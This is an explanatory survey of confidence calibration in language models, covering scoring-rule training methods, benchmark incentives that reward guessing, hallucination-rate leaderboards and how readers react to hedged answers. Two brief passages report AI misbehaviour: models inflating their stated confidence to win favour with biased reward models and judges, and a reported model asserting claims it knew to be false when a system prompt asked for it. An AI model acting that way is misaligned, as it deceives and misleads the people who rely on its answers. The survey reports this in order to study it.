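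The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, from one training run per method.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 71.7 | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2 | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO | 71.5 | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| CREDO | 75.3 | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| Two tokens, trained only through the reward | 69.5 | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| Written number, trained directly | 67.6 | 0.251 | 0.671 |
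| Correctness only, with a separate predictor | 70.2 | 0.106 | 0.902 |

CREDO's results depend on both the tokens and the direct training. The two-token confidence was badly calibrated when the model learned it only through a reward. A written number trained directly, through the average of its possible digits, was about as badly calibrated and much worse at identifying errors. In the last row, a small predictor attached to a model trained only for correctness came close to CREDO on mathematics, but on code its ECE was 0.125, compared with 0.052 for CREDO.

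A finer confidence scale helps anyone who wants to accept only answers above some threshold. On mathematics, RLCR's confidences allowed 15 usable thresholds, while CREDO's allowed 372. On code, half of DCPO's answers had the same confidence, the highest it gave, so no threshold could separate them.

The drawback is that a user reading the reply sees only one of two tokens, not the probability behind them. The developer has to display that probability or pass it to another program. CREDO therefore improves a measured confidence that someone still has to put into words.

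### An existing signal or a new one

These methods could teach a model either to assess its answers or to report an assessment it already makes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue for the second account in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Their reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward rearranged. On factual questions, training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent.

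The trained model's confidence is informative as well as lower on average. A model that always reported 0.358 would have a Brier score of 0.230, whereas the trained model scored 0.166. Rescaling the original model's confidence could not match this. In a separate comparison on five question sets, 69 per cent of wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5 after rescaling with a fitted temperature, compared with 3 per cent after training.

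Guo and colleagues then looked for changes inside the model. Training mainly changed the probabilities of the confidence digit and barely changed those of the reasoning. The hidden states for different replies kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another in every layer. When they instead trained the model to insert a marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable, the later layers changed much more.

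This fits the idea that training sharpens an existing signal but doesn't prove it, because a small new component could improve the reported number without changing the overall geometry much. More direct evidence comes from models that had no calibration training but still contained information about whether their answers were correct. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the RLVR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, but the probabilities of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. Fan and colleagues' separate predictor likewise reached 0.90 on a model trained only for correctness.

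On unfamiliar questions, though, RLCR's stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the RLVR model's token probabilities (0.68 compared with 0.60). RLCR may have taught the model a more general way to use the signal, or improved the signal itself.

### Preference judgements on open requests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers a program or another model can mark right or wrong, whereas preference training mostly deals with requests such as drafting a letter or explaining a diagnosis.

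Adding a proper score to a preference reward would not automatically make confidence accurate. Suppose the judges' score rises by b for each unit of stated confidence, and the developer adds a Brier penalty with weight k. The part of the expected reward that depends on q is

b × q − k(q − p)²,

which is highest at q = p + b/(2k), up to the limit of 1. With b at 0.2 and k at 1, a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right does best by claiming 70 per cent. A proper score limits the effect of the judges' bias without removing it.

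A larger k shrinks the exaggeration but brings back the "Tuesday" problem. An honest attempt receives an average penalty of k × p(1 − p), which can be as much as k/4, while a surely wrong answer with zero confidence receives none. The judges' preference for a genuine attempt has to outweigh that penalty. A cleaner solution is to hide the stated confidence from the judges, as PPO-C does, so that b is zero, though hedging in the rest of the reply could still influence them.

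In one of their smaller experiments, Damani and colleagues applied RLCR to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had already undergone preference training with DPO. On HotpotQA, the resulting model had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 after correctness-only training, and almost the same accuracy. AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.51, so RLCR improved the overall level of confidence much more than how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The experiment did not test whether people still liked the model's replies to ordinary requests.

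Some methods come closer to preference training. Damani and colleagues describe LACIE, which trains a speaker model with rewards that depend on how confident a listener model infers it to be. This suits ordinary conversation better than a numerical confidence score does, because listeners react to tone as well as to percentages. Fan and colleagues suggest that CREDO could learn from graded scores on open-ended tasks, since its squared error doesn't require a target of 0 or 1.

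### Long answers

A single confidence score is hard to interpret when a reply makes many claims. If each of ten independent claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. A reader would usually rather know which claim is doubtful. Tan and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes one answer that is wholly right or wholly wrong.

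LoVeC, a method from Tan and colleagues, has the model attach a confidence to each sentence. It then scores that confidence with a logarithmic rule, based on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. This extends proper scoring to long answers, but the model also learns to predict any mistakes the judge makes.

A training method that scores each sentence also needs to reward informative ones. Under a proper score alone, a sentence that is certain to be true earns the maximum, so a model could do well by filling a biography with safe remarks and leaving out the disputed dates. A bonus for correctness solves the equivalent problem in short answers, but in long ones the bonus would have to depend on how useful each true sentence is to the reader, which again requires a preference judgement.

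## Observations of deployed models and of the people who read them

Outsiders can't inspect the weights or training methods of the commercial models most people use, but researchers can ask such a model how sure it is and compare its reply with the facts. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They registered their analyses in advance. These models are well behind those of late 2026, but the study shows a pattern that affects any calibration score.

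On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence in their chosen answers and got 79 per cent right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6 per cent. They were also overconfident on HaluEval, where they rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them false. On easier science and reading questions, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident.

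Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, which cut the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. These replies were too few to change the averages much, but they were some of the models' plainest expressions of doubt.

### A test with known probabilities

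The question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers can check each stated probability without waiting for an outcome. The prompt also defines the reference class, which is everyone of that sex who has reached that age.

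With a margin of one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2 per cent, but the actual probability was 9.6 per cent. With a margin of 20 years, their stated probability averaged 80.5 per cent, and the actual probability was 92.0 per cent. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

The last column of the table shows how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A value near 0 means a model's confidence fell about as fast as its chance of being right, and a value near 1 means its confidence hardly fell.

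| Model | Actual probability (%) | Stated confidence (%) | ECE | Growth of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models, average | 54.2 | 53.5 | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models, average | 52.8 | 66.5 | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| GPT-o3 (reasoning) | 54.2 | 54.1 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0 | 79.8 | 0.267 | 1.00 |

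The best possible guesses would score 56.8 per cent, so these models guessed about equally well. Their confidence varied much more. Claude Haiku 3 averaged about 80 per cent and barely lowered its confidence when the margin narrowed. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models gave a multiple of five 91 per cent of the time, and the reasoning models did so 61 per cent of the time.

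All 11 models are finished commercial or open-weight products, so post-training doesn't prevent a model from stating calibrated confidence, at least when the prompt makes the difficulty clear. Michael and colleagues compare the reasoning models' advantage to how people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. But the chat models also received instructions to reason step by step, so the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from their training or their greater ability.

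### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise. A harder question lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only to the extent that the model detects the difficulty.

The effect can appear even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy for a model, which gets 90 per cent of them right, and half are hard, with 50 per cent right. Suppose also that the model classifies questions as easy or hard correctly three times out of four. Three-quarters of the questions it classifies as easy are easy, so it gets 80 per cent of that group right. The same calculation gives 60 per cent for the questions it classifies as hard. If its confidence is 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, it is perfectly calibrated.

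Now an evaluator sorts the questions by their real difficulty. On the easy ones, the model gave a confidence of 0.8 three-quarters of the time and 0.6 otherwise, an average of 0.75, so it looks underconfident by 15 points. On the hard ones, its average confidence was 0.65, so it looks overconfident by 15 points. These gaps appear even though the model made the best use of the information it had, because the evaluator had information about difficulty that the model lacked.

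The mix of questions therefore affects the overall result. If a test has four hard questions for every easy one, this model's average confidence is 67 per cent and its accuracy is 58 per cent, so it is nine points overconfident. If the test has four easy questions for every hard one, the figures are 73 and 82 per cent, and the model is nine points underconfident, even though it judges questions in the same way. The nine points of average overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found likewise reflect both the models and the question sets.

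LifeEval's results need a different explanation, because the prompt states the margin and so indicates how hard the task is. A model that gives a one-year margin a 34 per cent chance has adjusted its confidence too little for that difficulty.

A favourable verdict can also depend on the test. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) gave 20 models 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and called their confidence well calibrated. The models averaged 81 per cent accuracy and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Accuracy fell steadily as their uncertainty rose, and the most confident replies were right more than 90 per cent of the time. These results are good evidence that the models' confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but weaker evidence of calibration, because a model that rates its confidence 10 out of 10 and is right 92 per cent of the time is overconfident.

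Models' confidence may vary with difficulty even less than people's does. Xu, Wen and colleagues found this in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B (*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*). When the researchers told the models to answer as an expert, a layperson or someone of a particular race, gender or age, their stated confidence followed stereotypes.

Researchers can detect some overconfidence without knowing the correct answers. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 policy debates among ten models and had each debater privately rate its chance of winning after every round. Only one side can win, so over many debates the ratings should average 50 per cent. If both sides give themselves a 70 per cent chance, they are overconfident by 20 points on average, whoever wins. As the title indicates, both sides tended to expect victory.

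### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

These studies all asked for a rating, which ordinary users seldom do. Without a rating, the clearest sign of a model's uncertainty is often whether it answers at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests encourage models to answer even when they don't know. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Sampling confidence would have revealed the model's uncertainty, since no date came up twice.

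Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to base training. No pattern in the training text predicts a stranger's birthday, so a base model must have seen the birthday, preferably more than once, to get it right. They show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. The bound subtracts a term for one kind of miscalibration, so it is strongest for well-calibrated base models. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid every such error but would predict text very badly.

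Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when its confidence is low, but most tests would give it a lower score for doing so. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

They propose that evaluators choose a threshold t and use the same payoffs as in Tan and colleagues' later account of when to trust an answer: 1 point for a right answer, a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, and 0 for declining. A model with confidence c that answers can expect

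c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if c is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. The table shows the expected score from answering at two levels of confidence.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

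(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that it should apply on the main benchmarks developers already compete on. They think a few extra tests for hallucination would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing.

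Stating the penalty for wrong answers also makes comparisons between models fairer. If the penalty is unstated, the ranking depends on its size, because a heavier penalty favours models that decline to answer more often. If it is stated, a single model can score best at every penalty level by answering only when its confidence exceeds the corresponding threshold, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for this by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence or grouping different wordings of the same answer.

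### How far the argument reaches

The arithmetic is sound, and the RLCR experiments support the general idea, but the argument explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. A grader that checks only the date gives "probably 7 March" the same mark as "7 March", so sounding sure does not raise a model's score.

The incentive to sound sure most likely comes from judges. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this incentive to reward models and AI judges that favour long, fluent and confident replies and miss subtle errors in them. The bias that Leng and colleagues measured in reward models fits this explanation.

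A penalty also can't give a model information it lacks. A model that is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones will answer all of them or none, whatever the threshold.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is crude. It sorts replies into right, wrong and "I don't know", although a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant. It also treats a biography with one false date as an error, the same as a biography that is false throughout.

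### The strongest models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a penalty of this kind in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which it launched in October 2026. The test covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The test measures confidence only by whether a model answers or declines.

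Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, at its maximum effort setting. It answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 12 per cent wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the model's release date as 9 November.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, the rate is about 12/21, or 57 per cent, calculated from rounded figures. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) gives 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4 per cent.

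When the Anthropic and OpenAI models don't know an answer, they give a wrong one more than half the time, while the Gemini models nearly always decline to answer. The difference in behaviour is large, but the hallucination rate does not measure calibration error. Suppose a model has 0.87 confidence in each of 91 answers, gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and declines nine other questions. It is perfectly calibrated on the questions it answered, yet its hallucination rate is 57 per cent, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it did not answer correctly. A model can also lower its rate by declining more often, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8 per cent, belongs to the small LFM3-1.7B.

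Gemini 4 Carbon probably gets fewer questions right because it is cautious. The top three net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest is 64, so Carbon can't have scored higher than that. Since Carbon's hallucination rate is 4 per cent, it can't have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right.

Which model is preferable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were 9 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 108 = −29, worse than declining every question. A model with Carbon's hallucination rate and an accuracy of 60 per cent would score about 46. But Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the prompt stated such a heavy penalty, so we can't tell from its present answers how it would score under that rule. This is a good argument for stating the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

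Developers evidently adjust this balance from one release to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. If that score also subtracts wrong answers from right ones, slightly fewer than half of the added answers were right, which is close to the break-even point for a threshold of 0.5.

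Scores on the test have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder version, from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it hallucinated less than its rivals. Fable 5.2 hallucinates at about the same rate as the OpenAI models, so its lead over them must come mainly from knowing more. A model can therefore get a better net score by knowing more, without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know.

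### Scores that include confidence

Tests that penalise guessing have become somewhat more widely used. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced MMLU-Pro and two other tests in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a combined ranking of models, with a set that includes AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience is still one of the current index's nine components, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

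The company goes further in its Decision Index, which is mainly for specialised models that choose from a fixed set of options and give each a probability. For most of its tests, Artificial Analysis scores each question as

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²),

where p is the probability of the chosen option and c is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Apart from the scale, this is the RLCR reward. A right answer with a probability of 0.9 scores 99.5, and a wrong one scores 9.5. The index includes adapted versions of AA-Omniscience and of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, the latter with an option to decline.

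The score is proper, but its penalty for overconfidence is small when a model is accurate. If a model is right on a share a of questions and always reports that share, it scores 50 × (1 − a)² more than a model with the same answers that always reports 1. The difference is 8 points out of 100 at 60 per cent accuracy, 2 points at 80 per cent, and about an eighth of a point at 95 per cent. A developer trying to rank higher would usually gain more by raising accuracy than by improving calibration. Readers interested in calibration still need the separate calibration figures.

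Another part of the index tests whether a model's probabilities stay the same when the evaluator reorders or rewords the options, or negates the question. The model scores zero on a question if its preferred option changes, and otherwise loses points if the probability varies. This test is close to the coherence standard that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs.

### What readers do with confidence

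Calibrated confidence is useful only if people respond to it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues as evidence that people adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. They also cite research in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right ones that sounded hesitant. Readers often have no other clue to whether an answer is right, so they cannot easily correct for a misleading tone. Non-experts struggle to spot an invented drug dosage, for example, and models have presented fabricated court decisions with complete confidence.

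Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a reader checks every answer that sounds unsure. If the model sounds certain each time, the reader checks nothing and acts on 20 errors. If it hedges on 30 answers, 15 of them wrong, the reader makes 30 checks and acts on five errors. If it hedges on all 100, the reader has to check everything or learn to ignore the hedges. The benefit comes from hedging more often on wrong answers than on right ones (discrimination), so more hedging doesn't help by itself.

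Ulmer and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, argue that people interpret a model's statements as they would another person's, so an accurate probability can still mislead if the wording is unnatural. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", which is a reasonable credence but an absurd thing to say, and "I don't know" would serve the reader better.

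A firm tone may also come from instructions the reader never sees. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when a business's standing instructions (the system prompt) called for it and the model judged the harm to be low.

### Do people find hedged answers less helpful?

Many papers assume that people prefer confident answers, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Michael and colleagues say only that RLHF may teach models to report greater confidence if users prefer assurance. Reward models' bias toward confident answers suggests that people do prefer them, since those models learned from preference judgements.

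Of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench, which measures helpfulness, gave any credit for "I don't know". WildBench uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues note that under its grading instructions, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" reply that contains a hallucination. This shows how some developers define helpfulness, but users may define it differently.

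Ratings of single replies are also a poor way to detect the value of calibration. In the example with 100 answers, a rater who can't check the facts might mark down all 30 hedges, since a hedge makes any one reply look weaker. A rater who knows the right answers might object to the 15 hedges on correct answers but should welcome the 15 on wrong ones. Only someone who relies on the model many times sees the full benefit, which is avoiding 15 errors by making 30 checks. This is worthwhile if one error is worse than two checks.

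Calibration and perceived helpfulness can conflict, especially when raters judge one reply at a time and can't tell whether it is true. The conflict is weaker if the model states its confidence only on request, as the reasoning models did on LifeEval, or if an application shows its confidence as a number beside the answer and leaves the prose unchanged. Cautious models have remained competitive even though declining to answer withholds some right answers. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon just behind GPT-6.2 Astra in its Intelligence Index, although the index measures task performance, not how much people like the replies.
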